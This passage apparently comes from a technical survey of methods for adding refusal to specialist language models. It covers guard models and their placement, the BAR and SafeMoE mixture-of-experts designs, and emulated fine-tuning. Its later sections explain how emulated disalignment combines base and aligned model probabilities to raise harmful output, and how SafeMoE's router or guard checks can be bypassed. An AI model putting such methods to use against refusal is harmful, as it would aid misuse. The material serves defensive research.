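| Qwen3Guard-8B, unmodified | 76.1% | 26.6 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 68.8 | 84.8% | 28.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 89.0% | 70.5 | 81.5% | 19.2 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2% | 71.0 | 87.1% | 30.4 |

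The unmodified guards' category scores are low partly because each guard learned a different list of categories. Their accuracy on the simpler task of classifying samples as safe or unsafe is more informative. Even the best unmodified guard in the paper, Qwen3Guard-4B, misclassified 23% of samples.

Mo and colleagues conclude that a single model has difficulty learning the different boundaries that different threats require. The results for separate domains partly support this. On agent safety, a specialised guard with 0.6 billion parameters scored 94.4, while general guards scored 80.6 at the same size and 83.1 with 8 billion parameters. The small specialised guards also outscored the small general guard on physical harm (78.6 against 73.1) and cybersecurity (83.7 against 80.6), but scored slightly lower on non-violent misconduct.

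These advantages mostly disappeared in the complete system, which beat the best single fine-tuned guard by less than half a point on familiar data. One reason may be that datasets about agents supply only about 8% of the samples, so a large gain there hardly changes overall accuracy. Another is that the router can choose the wrong guards, and a guard cannot flag a sample it never receives. Fine-tuning on consistent labels helped far more than dividing the work among several guards.

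The stronger argument for separate guards is that they are easier to extend. When Mo and colleagues added threat domains one at a time, single guards got worse at categorising violations overall, just as specialist models lose their refusal behaviour during fine-tuning. With RouteGuard, the researchers left the existing guards unchanged, trained a new one and updated the router with a fifth of the data. An operator could also attach a cybersecurity guard directly to a code specialist, since the system already routes requests to it, although the researchers did not test this.

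### Judging code and mathematics

Guards perform much worse on code than on AdvBench. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested them on requests for insecure code and on harmless programming requests. Llama Guard 2 flagged 22% of the insecure requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The smallest Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) flagged about 46% of each, which is no better than chance. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety flagged none of the requests.

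Checking the answer as well as the request did not reliably help. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught 71% of insecure cases, up from 31%, but its false alarms rose from 28% to 60%. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, still caught about 30%, with few false alarms.

Code specialists have the same weakness, so a guard trained mainly on prose may add least where they need it most.

*Scam2Prompt* (2025) examines malicious code that models write in response to ordinary-looking requests from developers. No filter could reasonably block those requests, so a guardrail has to check the code itself. The researchers found only one suitable open guardrail for this, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails with a guard model derived from Llama Guard.

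None of these tests covers mathematical text. A guard can probably recognise a harmful question that a user asks a maths specialist in plain words, but it may not recognise a harmful calculation written mostly in symbols, especially after an orchestrator has removed the context.

### Four places for the check

In a system with an orchestrator, the operator has to decide which text the guard reads. The table compares four positions for the guard in a job that the orchestrator splits into five sub-tasks.

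| Position | What the guard reads | What it tends to miss | Checks per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before routing | The whole request, in the user's words | Harm that appears only in the answer or during the work | 1 |
| Each sub-task | One instruction to a specialist | Harm spread over several sub-tasks | 5 |
| Each specialist's output | The finished code or text | The purpose of the output | 5 |
| The assembled answer | The original request and the final reply | Actions that agents have already taken | 1 |

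Checking requests before routing uses the least compute, because blocked requests never reach a specialist model. The guard also gets the fullest account of what the user wants, but it can still miss harmful requests. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful tasks for computer-using agents into steps that look harmless on their own. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 27% of the tasks even when given all the steps together. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%, so size made little difference.

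In the same test, guards detected little from one sub-task alone. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of the first steps and Qwen3Guard-0.6B flagged 2%. Llama Guard's rate rose to 12% after it read two steps and 22% after three. A service that checks sub-tasks should therefore resubmit the earlier ones with each new one, although this means more text to process each time.

A check on each specialist's output can examine the actual code and stop it before it runs. The check depends on how well the guard analyzes code, and the guard may need the original request to distinguish a backup tool from ransomware. The check also delays the work. Red Hat's version of the TrustyAI service processes each output whole, so the next step must wait for the specialist to finish and the detector to return a score.

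A check on the assembled answer can catch harm that the request didn't reveal. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one check before the answer and another after it. In the paper's example, a user asks how to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The first check passes the question, but the answer details the stages of an attack, so the second check flags it and the system refuses. Such a check can also cause over-refusal, since a security trainer might ask the same question. The system wrongly refused 7.9% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 18% to 55% for similar methods.

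The team behind GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, added a check on its answers after testers found problems that the developers didn't think better prompts could solve. Their decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares using one model call for all the rules with using a separate call for each rule. Separate calls are more transparent and flexible, but they use more tokens, take longer and cost more. With either design, the operator still pays for all the work that went into a blocked answer.

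False alarms also accumulate. Suppose each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless text and the errors are independent. Five checks would then block about 10% of harmless jobs, and all 12 checks in the table would block about 22%. The total would be lower if the same jobs tended to trigger several checks.

The extra computing time is easier to reduce. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeRoute* that a small guard handles most inputs as well as a large one. They trained a router to send only the difficult inputs to the large guard, which balanced computing time and accuracy better than the other methods they tested.

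### Advice to those who deploy open models

NVIDIA, Mistral and DeepSeek leave much of the protection to whoever deploys their open models. Companies whose platforms run such models give more practical advice.

Red Hat now describes the TrustyAI orchestrator as a legacy feature and recommends NeMo Guardrails instead. NeMo Guardrails also checks requests and answers, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to submit other text for checking, such as the data that passes between an agent and its tools. Because the service can change or drop parts of a request on the way to the model, Red Hat suggests calling the model and the guardrails separately in systems that rely on tool calls. The system's own software then has to act on each verdict, and several of the agent frameworks that Arora and colleagues tested failed at this step. A newer feature checks agents' tool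 calls automatically at a shared gateway, but Red Hat does not yet recommend it for production.

NeMo Guardrails can also use a general language model as the judge, with a written policy in its prompt. The judge may be the same model that writes the answers, but that would be a poor choice for an unaligned specialist, because its verdicts could be as permissive as its answers. Red Hat also explains how to use a separate judge, but warns that small models may be less accurate on complex content and advises operators to test them on realistic examples.

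The policy also needs testing. One of Red Hat's sample policies includes a rule that user messages "should not contain code or ask to execute code". A judge that followed this rule would block much of a code specialist's legitimate work.

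## A network with a separate safety expert

A guardrail service adds refusal from outside the models. Developers can also build refusal into a single network by training a safety component separately and joining it to the maths and code components. The result is a mixture of experts, so the safety component can only influence the text the network writes and cannot stop a request.

In April 2026, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley published a method of this kind, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They used it to add experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter chat model based on Ai2's Olmo 2.

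### How BAR builds the network

Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which relates each token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. BAR keeps one attention part per layer but places five feed-forward networks side by side. Four are the new experts. The fifth, the anchor, is a frozen copy of the chat model's own feed-forward network. A small router in each layer weights the five for every token, and the layer computes

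output = p₁F₁(x) + p₂F₂(x) + … + p₅F₅(x)

where x is the vector for the token, Fᵢ(x) is the result from expert i and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. In the standard version all five experts run on every token, so the router can give the safety expert a small weight but can't leave it out.

The experts share everything else: the attention parts, the normalisation steps, the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, and the output layer that turns the final vector into token probabilities.

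Training has three stages:

1. Each expert trains separately, in a two-expert network with the anchor. The maths and code experts first train on a large body of text from their domain (mid-training), then on instructions and answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The tool-use and safety experts get only the instruction tuning. For the safety expert, this includes refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.
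2. The developers combine the four experts and the anchor in one network. Where separate training has changed the shared parameters, they take the average.
3. They train the routers on 5% of the instruction data from all domains and freeze everything else.

In the first stage, the shared parameters stay frozen during mid-training. Instruction tuning can change the embeddings and the output layer, and reinforcement learning can change all the shared parameters. When these parameters stayed frozen throughout, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its benchmark instead of 46.4, and the maths expert learned nothing from reinforcement learning.

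In the post announcing the work, also titled *Train separately, merge together*, the researchers list safety constraints among the behaviours that require changes to shared parameters. But the safety expert needed few such changes. It had only instruction tuning, so its attention parts stayed frozen, and its two-expert network still scored 94.6 on safety. The researchers did not test safety training with the embeddings and output layer also frozen.

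The new experts' feed-forward networks are copied from the pre-trained model, as it was before chat training. Morrison and colleagues chose this to free each expert from the behavioural constraints of chat training, while the anchor preserves the chat model's abilities. The new networks therefore start without any refusals that chat training may have taught, and most of the tendency to refuse has to come from their own training data and the shared parameters.

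### What the safety expert adds

The table shows safety scores as Morrison and colleagues added experts one at a time. The first four columns of scores come from sets of harmful requests, including jailbreaks collected from the internet (DAN). The fifth measures how well the model avoids refusing harmless requests from the WildJailbreak set. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Network | HarmBench | TrustLLM | WildGuard | DAN | Harmless requests | Average |
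|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chat model | 52.8 | 21.8 | 68.4 | 13.3 | 100.0 | 51.3 |
| + maths expert | 62.5 | 50.8 | 77.2 | 58.3 | 98.8 | 69.5 |
| + code expert | 59.4 | 60.2 | 78.1 | 65.7 | 98.8 | 72.4 |
| + tool-use expert | 62.8 | 63.3 | 77.6 | 72.0 | 98.8 | 74.9 |
| + safety expert | 90.0 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |

The average is hard to interpret because it combines refusal with over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score 80, and one that answered everything would score 20. On the four harmful sets alone, the safety expert raised the average from 68.9 to 95.5. The failure rate therefore fell from about 31% to less than 5%, but over-refusal rose from about 1% to 12%.

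Adding the safety expert raised the overall average by 19.1 points, the largest single increase. But the average had already risen by 23.6 points, mostly when the maths expert joined. The refusals more likely came from the general instruction data that the researchers mixed into every expert's training than from maths problems. Their experiment without these data, which used two-expert networks after instruction tuning, suggests this.

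| Expert | Safety average, domain data only | Safety average, with general data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.2 | 72.7 |
| Code | 65.4 | 77.3 |
| Tool use | 73.2 | 79.1 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 |

With maths data alone, the network did worse than the initial chat model, much as stand-alone models lose refusals during maths training. Adding general data made it do better than the initial model. General data helped the code expert mainly on jailbreaks, where the DAN score rose from 42.7 to 75.7, while the HarmBench score hardly changed. The tool-use expert trained without general data scored 89.1 on HarmBench but only 62.8 on harmless requests, so it seems to have refused too often.

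The initial chat model scored only 51.3, even though it had also trained on the general data. Its training ended with reinforcement learning on following instructions precisely, which may have weakened its refusals, though Morrison and colleagues don't test this.

The gains of two or three points from the code and tool-use experts in the first table could easily be noise, because the paper gives two safety averages for the maths expert with the anchor, 75.4 and 69.5.

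### Running fewer experts

A mixture of experts can save computation by running only the experts with the highest weights for each token. Morrison and colleagues trained routers for each possible number of active experts.

| Active experts | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 12.2 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 23.4 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 94.5 | 55.1 | 48.5 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 56.2 | 49.9 |

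Safety held up far better than maths or code, probably because a refusal takes only a few predictable words, while a solution needs many correct steps.

With one active expert, the network still scored 80.6 on HarmBench, compared with 62.8 for the full network before the safety expert was added. The router must have selected the safety expert for many harmful requests, unless the shared parameters made the difference. They could have contributed, because the averaged embeddings and output layer include a quarter of the changes made during safety training. The two effects are hard to separate because the paper doesn't report which experts the router selects most often for harmful requests.

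### Retraining and merging as alternatives

Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with other ways of adding the same four abilities. Continual post-training keeps training the chat model on the new data. Retraining repeats the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on all the data together, with or without mid-training. BTX, an older method, trains complete models separately, then joins them in a mixture of experts. Weight merging averages separately trained models into one ordinary model.

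| Method | Safety average | Four harmful sets | Harmless requests | Score over all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 94.0 | 95.5 | 88.0 | 49.1 |
| BTX | 93.9 | 95.2 | 88.8 | 46.7 |
| Continual post-training | 93.1 | 94.1 | 89.2 | 45.3 |
| Retraining, no mid-training | 92.8 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 47.8 |
| Retraining, with mid-training | 90.4 | – | – | 50.5 |
| Weight merging, no mid-training | 78.5 | 73.5 | 98.8 | 36.9 |
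| Weight merging, with mid-training | 9.1 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 6.5 |

The researchers attribute BAR's lead over retraining to its separate training runs. In a single run, reinforcement learning on maths and code comes after the safety training and can erode it. The scores support this explanation only weakly. The model retrained without mid-training did about four points worse on harmful requests but almost eleven points better on harmless ones, so it may just refuse less readily, which could be better for a code or medical assistant.

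BAR has a clearer advantage in maintenance. When the researchers replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9 and the safety average fell only from 94.3 to 94.0. They had to retrain only the new expert and the routers. Developers should still remeasure refusal after each replacement, because the retrained routers may weight the safety expert differently.

Weight merging did much worse, and simple arithmetic suggests why. If n models start from the same weights θ₀ and training changes them by Δ₁ to Δₙ, their average is

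θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Averaging four specialists keeps only a quarter of the change from safety training. The merged model scored 73.5 on the harmful sets, closer to BAR's score without its safety expert (68.9) than with it (95.5). BAR averages only the shared parameters and keeps the safety expert's feed-forward networks intact.

Merging after mid-training left a model that could do almost nothing, scoring 0.3 on maths and 0.4 on code. The safety tests apparently check for a recognisable refusal, which broken text doesn't contain, so the model's safety average of 9.1 doesn't mean that it gave dangerous answers.

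Simple merging may spread or amplify the security weaknesses of the original models, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The survey describes a more selective method, SafeMERGE, which merges only certain layers to preserve a fine-tuned model's alignment.

### Harmful requests phrased as maths or code

BAR's safety average doesn't show how the network handles a harmful request phrased as a maths problem or a programming task. If BAR's router selects by subject, as some routers between whole models do, it might give most of the weight to the maths or code expert.

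*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that routing inside mixtures of experts depended much more on a request's topic than on whether the model refused. It studied ordinary mixtures without a dedicated safety expert, so BAR's router may behave differently. The router trained on safety examples as well as maths and code, but if most of the safety examples were in plain prose, it may not have learned to favour the safety expert when harmful requests contain code. A direct test would be to send the network malicious-code requests, such as those in MOCHA, with and without its safety expert.

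A network can also appear safer than its individual experts are. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines safety training that updates a whole mixture at once. This training could reduce harmful answers by steering requests to experts that already behaved safely, leaving the unsafe experts uncorrected. The researchers call this an alignment shortcut. When they restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed.

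Their remedy first identifies experts that are more active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the same request in plain form. It trains only those experts to refuse, keeping the routing fixed, and then trains the router to route the disguised request like the plain one. In three open models, this stopped nearly all the single-turn attacks they tested. Leaving out the router training increased over-refusal in one test, because harmless requests began to reach experts that had learned to refuse.

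BAR's design makes refusal depend on routing. Its last stage trains only the routers, so it cannot correct a maths or code expert that would help with a harmful request. Running all five experts reduces the danger because the safety expert always has some influence, but the router may give it too little weight to produce a refusal. Developers could reduce this dependence on the router by adding refusals of harmful maths and code requests to those experts' own training data.

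### SafeMoE and its unsafe experts

SafeMoE takes nearly the opposite approach. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained experts on harmful answers, then trained a router to combine those experts to produce safe answers. They wanted to replace blanket refusals with answers that decline the harmful part but still offer useful information. In one of their examples, a hotel owner asks how to neglect hygiene rules without getting caught, and the model suggests ways to meet the rules instead.

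The experts are low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen model's weights. The largest version adds 18 adapters to Mistral-7B, each trained on unsafe answers from one category of harm, such as cybercrime. At each layer the router picks two adapters for every token, and the output is

h = Wx + w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x

where W is the frozen weight matrix, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are the chosen adapters and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Only the router trains on safe answers. It needed 800 of them, which the researchers collected from GPT-4 in four of the harm categories.

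GPT-4o rated 90.8% of SafeMoE's answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF test questions safe, compared with 17.4% for unmodified Mistral-7B. PKU-SafeRLHF was also the source of the harmful training answers. SafeMoE's safe answers scored 8.1 out of 10 for informativeness. Its answers were safe 97.2% of the time on AdvBench and 82.5% on HarmBench. SafeMoE refused 1.9% of the hard but harmless requests from OR-Bench, compared with 1.3% for the unmodified model.

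The gains were smaller elsewhere. A version built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe answers to only 62.4% of the PKU questions. On HarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions, the share of safe answers rose only from 59% to 65% for mathematics and logic, but reached at least 80% for each of the other nine topics. The sample appears small, judging by the scores, but the result is another reason to test maths separately. Hashemzadeh and colleagues also report some loss of ability on GSM8K and MMLU, without giving figures.

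To find out where the safety came from, they replaced the unsafe experts with others and trained the router on the same 800 answers, except in one version, where they trained everything on those answers alone. The table shows results for the four categories used in router training.

| What the four experts learned from | Safe answers | Informativeness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (SafeMoE) | 83.5% | 7.5 |
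| 8,000 safe answers | 88.2% | 8.2 |
| 800 safe answers | 73.1% | 7.6 |
| A fixed refusal | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| General medical, security, finance and mental-health data | 15.7% | 2.0 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 80.5% | 1.1 |

The researchers conclude that the experts supply knowledge while the router makes the answers safe. The last row partly supports this, since a router over random adapters produced mostly safe but useless answers. But the same router training gave only 15.7% safe answers with the general-knowledge experts, so safety also depends on the experts.

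Experts trained on 8,000 safe answers did better than the unsafe experts on both measures. Hashemzadeh and colleagues argue that harmful answers are plentiful, while safe and informative ones are expensive to collect. They don't claim that harmful data are better. A developer who can afford the safe data therefore has little reason to take on the added risk.

### If the router fails or someone removes an expert

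SafeMoE is risky because the harmful knowledge remains in the network. Without the router, the individual experts gave safe answers only 2.8% of the time. Safety also collapsed when the researchers chose one expert for a whole response instead of choosing again for each token. Anyone with the weights could bypass the router, so the researchers have withheld the unsafe experts and call this the main safeguard.

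The SafeMoE paper describes the model as robust when users can reach it only through an online service, because an automated attack succeeded on just 1% of HarmBench requests. The same attack succeeded on 25% of questions from PKU-SafeRLHF. The 1% figure also calls for caution, because even without an attack, the judge rated 17.5% of the HarmBench answers as not safe. The HarmBench tests with and without the attack must have used different standards or different requests.

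BAR would probably fail less severely, because its maths, code and tool-use experts trained on general data that seem to have taught them to refuse some requests. But because its experts are separate, developers can easily leave out the safety expert. The model card, *BAR*, lists several versions for download, including a two-expert base for building new specialists. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes a Danish modular project that aims to let people download only the languages and domains they need and run the combined model on their own hardware. In such a system, a safety expert protects only those who include it, unless the developers also train the other experts to refuse.

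## Emulated fine-tuning and its use against refusal

With BAR, developers add refusal by training a safety expert and joining it to the specialists in one network. They can also leave every model unchanged and combine only their next-token probabilities, so that a small aligned model steers a large unaligned one towards refusing. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues developed the theory behind this method and named it emulated fine-tuning in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023). The same theory explains how someone can use an aligned model to undermine refusal.

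The researchers, at Stanford University, wanted to know which abilities a model gains in pre-training and which in fine-tuning, so they combined the pre-training of a model of one size with the fine-tuning of a model of another size. They were not mainly studying refusal.

### Fine-tuning as a change in probabilities

A language model gives a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a request x. Fine-tuning turns a base model, π_base, into a new model, π_ft. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each request, training looks for the model π that maximises

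(average of r(x, y) over responses from π) − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

The reward r(x, y) is a score for the response. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_base) over responses from π. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

The model that maximises this is

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

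where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative for any other model, so no model does better than π*.

The argument also works in the other direction. Take any fine-tuned model, however its developers trained it, and define the reward as

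r(x, y) = β log [π_ft(y | x) / π_base(y | x)]

With this reward, Z(x) is 1 and the best model is π_ft itself:

π_ft(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × [π_ft(y | x) / π_base(y | x)]

This factorization is trivially true, because π_base cancels, but it is useful. The first factor contains what the model learned in pre-training, and the ratio contains everything that fine-tuning changed. If the fine-tuning included effective harmlessness training, the ratio for a harmful request will tend to be above 1 for refusals and below 1 for harmful answers.

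### Applying a small model's change to a large one

Once the two factors are separate, they can come from models of different sizes. Let L be a large base model, B a small base model and A the fine-tuned version of B. Emulated fine-tuning gives each response a probability proportional to

L(y | x) × A(y | x) / B(y | x)

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model gives a high probability to places but can't identify the right one. The small base model also gives a high probability to the year of birth, so the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probabilities to the base model's (A/B) favours places over years. The large base model can identify the right city but might answer with the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the right city the most likely answer.

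A language model writes one token at a time, so in practice the method applies the formula to each next token t, given the request and the text so far:

p(t) = L(t) × A(t) / B(t) / Z, where Z is the sum of L(t) × A(t) / B(t) over the vocabulary

The three models must share a vocabulary, because the formula multiplies and divides their probabilities for the same token.

The method makes two approximations. It uses the small pair's ratio in place of the change that fine-tuning would have made to the large model. It also rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas the exact formula would rescale once, over all complete responses. There are too many responses to sum over. Rescaling at every token means that each token's probability doesn't account for how the formula would weight the text that could follow it.

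### Results for helpfulness, factuality and harmlessness

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon model families. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large base models had 65 to 180 billion. The test requests were 256 conversational prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset and 256 questions from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and estimated how likely a very critical user was to be satisfied with it.

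Applying a small model's fine-tuning to a large base model produced nearly 70% of the factuality gain that the large fine-tuned model showed over the small fine-tuned one. Helpfulness improved less. Applying a large model's fine-tuning to a small base model mostly improved helpfulness. The researchers concluded that larger-scale pre-training mainly adds knowledge, while larger-scale fine-tuning mainly makes responses more helpful.

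The factuality scores are somewhat uncertain. In a check on 100 responses, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any error. Since GPT-4 found errors in about half of the responses, the two would agree about 50% of the time by chance. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and judged GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

The experiment closest to refusal adjusted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained two versions of Llama-2-7B, one only to be helpful and one only to be harmless, and combined their rewards:

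r = λ r_help + (1 − λ) r_safe

The system behaves like the helpful version when λ = 1 and like the harmless one when λ = 0. Changing λ moved it smoothly between the two without further training. Applying the same mixture to the 70-billion-parameter base model gave more helpfulness for a given share of harmful responses.

This is evidence that harmlessness learned by a small model can carry over to a much larger unaligned one. But GPT-4 judged how harmful the responses were, not whether they were refusals, and the prompts were not a set of plainly criminal requests like AdvBench. The large model was also a base model, not a maths or code specialist.

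The three models can run faster together if the small fine-tuned model proposes several tokens and the other two then check them all at once. For Llama 2 on the ELI5 questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The large chat model alone generated 9.3 tokens per second.

### A worked example of steering towards refusal

Suppose a user asks a code specialist for a program to lock a hospital's files for ransom. The operator also runs a small base model and its aligned version. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the response can begin only with "Sure" or "No". All the probabilities are invented.

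| First token | Specialist (L) | Small base (B) | Small aligned (A) | A/B | L × A/B | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 8.6% |
| "No" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 4.8 | 0.48 | 91.4% |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.525, gives the last column. The specialist's chance of beginning with "No" rises from 10% to 91%.

A response that begins with "No" isn't necessarily a refusal. Suppose the next token is either "sorry" or "problem", and "No problem" leads to the program. After "No", the specialist gives "sorry" a probability of 0.4, the small base model 0.5 and the small aligned model 0.9. The same calculation raises the specialist's 0.4 to 0.857, so the system refuses with probability 0.914 × 0.857, or 78%, compared with 4% for the specialist alone. If steering stopped after the first token, the system would refuse only 37% of the time.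 This is one reason to keep steering beyond the opening of a response, especially with a model like DeepSeek-Math, which can begin a refusal and then answer anyway.

The example also shows the effect of rescaling at every token. If the small models agree on everything that follows "Sure", the exact formula gives a refusal probability of 77% instead of 78%. The difference is small here but can grow over a long response.

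The method multiplies the specialist's probabilities, so it works less well on a specialist that gives refusal very little probability. If the specialist in the example gave "No" a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, the same pair of small models would raise it only to about 9%. SPECTRA, the weight-editing method, has a similar limitation.

The small aligned model also has to recognise the harm. If a request is too technical or too well disguised for it to do so, its probabilities will hardly differ from those of its base model, so the ratio between them will be close to 1 and the specialist will answer as usual.

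The ratio contains everything the small model learned in fine-tuning, including its style and way of solving problems, so applying it to a maths specialist could make its maths worse. An operator could reduce this risk by choosing two small models that differ only in harmlessness training. Later protective methods mix models in other ways. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), for example, uses a small aligned model to steer a larger one.

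### How the same information can undermine refusal

If harmlessness training amounts to a difference between two sets of probabilities, anyone who can read both sets can see what the training encouraged and discouraged, and can use that information to strengthen or weaken refusal.

In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that people can exploit this difference to produce harmful text without training any model. They tested four pairs of base and aligned models, from the Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral and Alpaca families, on harmful and harmless queries from three datasets, and used two automated classifiers to judge the responses. Of the four training-free methods compared, theirs produced the highest rate of harmful responses in 43 of the 48 combinations of model family, dataset, query type and classifier. Stronger alignment did not protect the models, because it generally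 makes the difference between base and aligned probabilities more informative about what is harmful.

Llama 2 is the clearest example of this because Meta had explicitly optimised its chat model for safety. In the comparison tests, the chat model gave harmful responses to 2.1% of all queries and the base model to 21.3%. Combining the two raised the rate to 37.0%. According to the abstract, the method doubles the harmfulness of the base models, but the average increase ranged from a factor of about 1.6 for Llama 1 to 2.1 for Alpaca.

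Zhou and colleagues also gave a series of models increasing amounts of harmlessness training. Up to a point, the attack produced more harmful results with safer models. With the most strongly aligned models, the trend reversed, and the attack tended to produce short responses with less potential for harm. Very strong alignment may therefore offer some protection, although this result comes from a controlled experiment with one dataset.

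The added danger is smaller than these rates suggest. The attack requires a base model, which is already unaligned and answers many harmful requests by itself. Anyone who has the weights of an aligned model can also weaken its refusals by fine-tuning it. The attack makes misuse easier because it requires no training, but it doesn't give people access to a model that was otherwise secure. The classifiers also measured whether a response was harmful, not whether it would help anyone carry out a crime. Most of the tests used models with 7 billion parameters.

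### Which systems expose the necessary probabilities

The attack requires an aligned model and a related base model that share a vocabulary, and it needs access to both models' token probabilities over that whole vocabulary. The models don't have to come from the same family. The attack also worked on cross-family pairs from Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca, which share a vocabulary.

Open model families meet these conditions when their developers publish both the base and aligned versions, as with all four families in the study, because anyone who runs a model can read all of its probabilities. If a developer publishes only the aligned model, the method needs another available base model with the same vocabulary. Open models now include larger and newer ones than those in these tests. For example, NVIDIA (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a model for reasoning, coding and tool use released in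 August 2026, under a licence that lets anyone download and run it.

Users of a finished product normally receive only text, so the attack doesn't let them defeat an online assistant's refusals by typing requests into it, even if the assistant relies on open models. The risk is that they download the same models and run them elsewhere, without the system's router, guard models or final check.

Some services for software developers return token probabilities, usually as logarithms called logprobs. DeepInfra, which hosts open models, returns up to 20 alternatives for each token, out of a vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. Zhou and colleagues left open whether an attacker could succeed with so few alternatives. The limit hardly matters for an open model, since the attacker can download the weights.

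Major providers of closed models now expose less than they used to:

- **OpenAI:** The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, do not support logprobs, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. For the previous generation, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they have turned reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.
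- **Anthropic:** Developers can call Claude models with software written for OpenAI's service. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* specifies that this interface ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that part of the response empty.
- **xAI:** Models from Grok 4.20 onwards do not return logprobs. xAI ignores the setting without giving an error.
- **Google:** In July 2025, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. Google later withdrew them from the Gemini 3 series, according to a reply on its developer forum to J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The user could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 had returned logprobs and then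 stopped.

None of these providers gives emulated disalignment as the reason, and they may have had others, such as making their models harder to copy. Either way, an attacker can't get the required probabilities from the newest closed models through these interfaces. Even where a closed model still returns a few alternatives per token, the attacker would also need probabilities from a related base model, which the provider may not offer.

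### What providers can do

A company that serves a closed model can withhold token probabilities or return them for only a few tokens. Withholding them is safest, because nobody has established how small that number must be to prevent the attack. The company should also avoid offering a base model and its aligned version through the same service with full probabilities for both.

Developers of open models have fewer options. They can publish the aligned model without its base, but researchers and specialist developers use base models for legitimate work, and withholding the base does not prevent harmful fine-tuning of the aligned model. Zhou and colleagues suggest designing alignment methods that better withstand this kind of attack, but do not propose or test one. Developers could also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data. Recombining probabilities can only bring out what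 the models have learned, so filtering should limit the harm whichever method an attacker uses. However, it could also remove knowledge that medical or security specialists need.

Withholding probabilities also limits what developers can do. DeepInfra lists uncertainty estimates and confidence scores among the uses of logprobs. Steering a specialist as described above also requires them, so a developer can't use a closed model without logprobs as the aligned half of the pair. For now, protecting a specialist this way requires open models, whose probabilities are also available to attackers.

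## An aligned model that begins the specialist's answer

Emulated fine-tuning adjusts every token of an answer and needs three models with the same vocabulary. AlignBeam, which Chawla and colleagues published in June 2026, needs only the specialist and one small aligned model, and the two can have different vocabularies. The small model, called the safety anchor, influences the first few tokens of the answer, usually six. The specialist writes the rest, and neither model's weights change.

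In nearly all the experiments, the anchor is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general chat model with 3 billion parameters. It receives a two-line safety instruction.

### From request to answer

AlignBeam works in three phases:

1. Both models read the request and assign probabilities to the first token. The software mixes the two sets of probabilities and uses the three most probable tokens to start three candidate answers.
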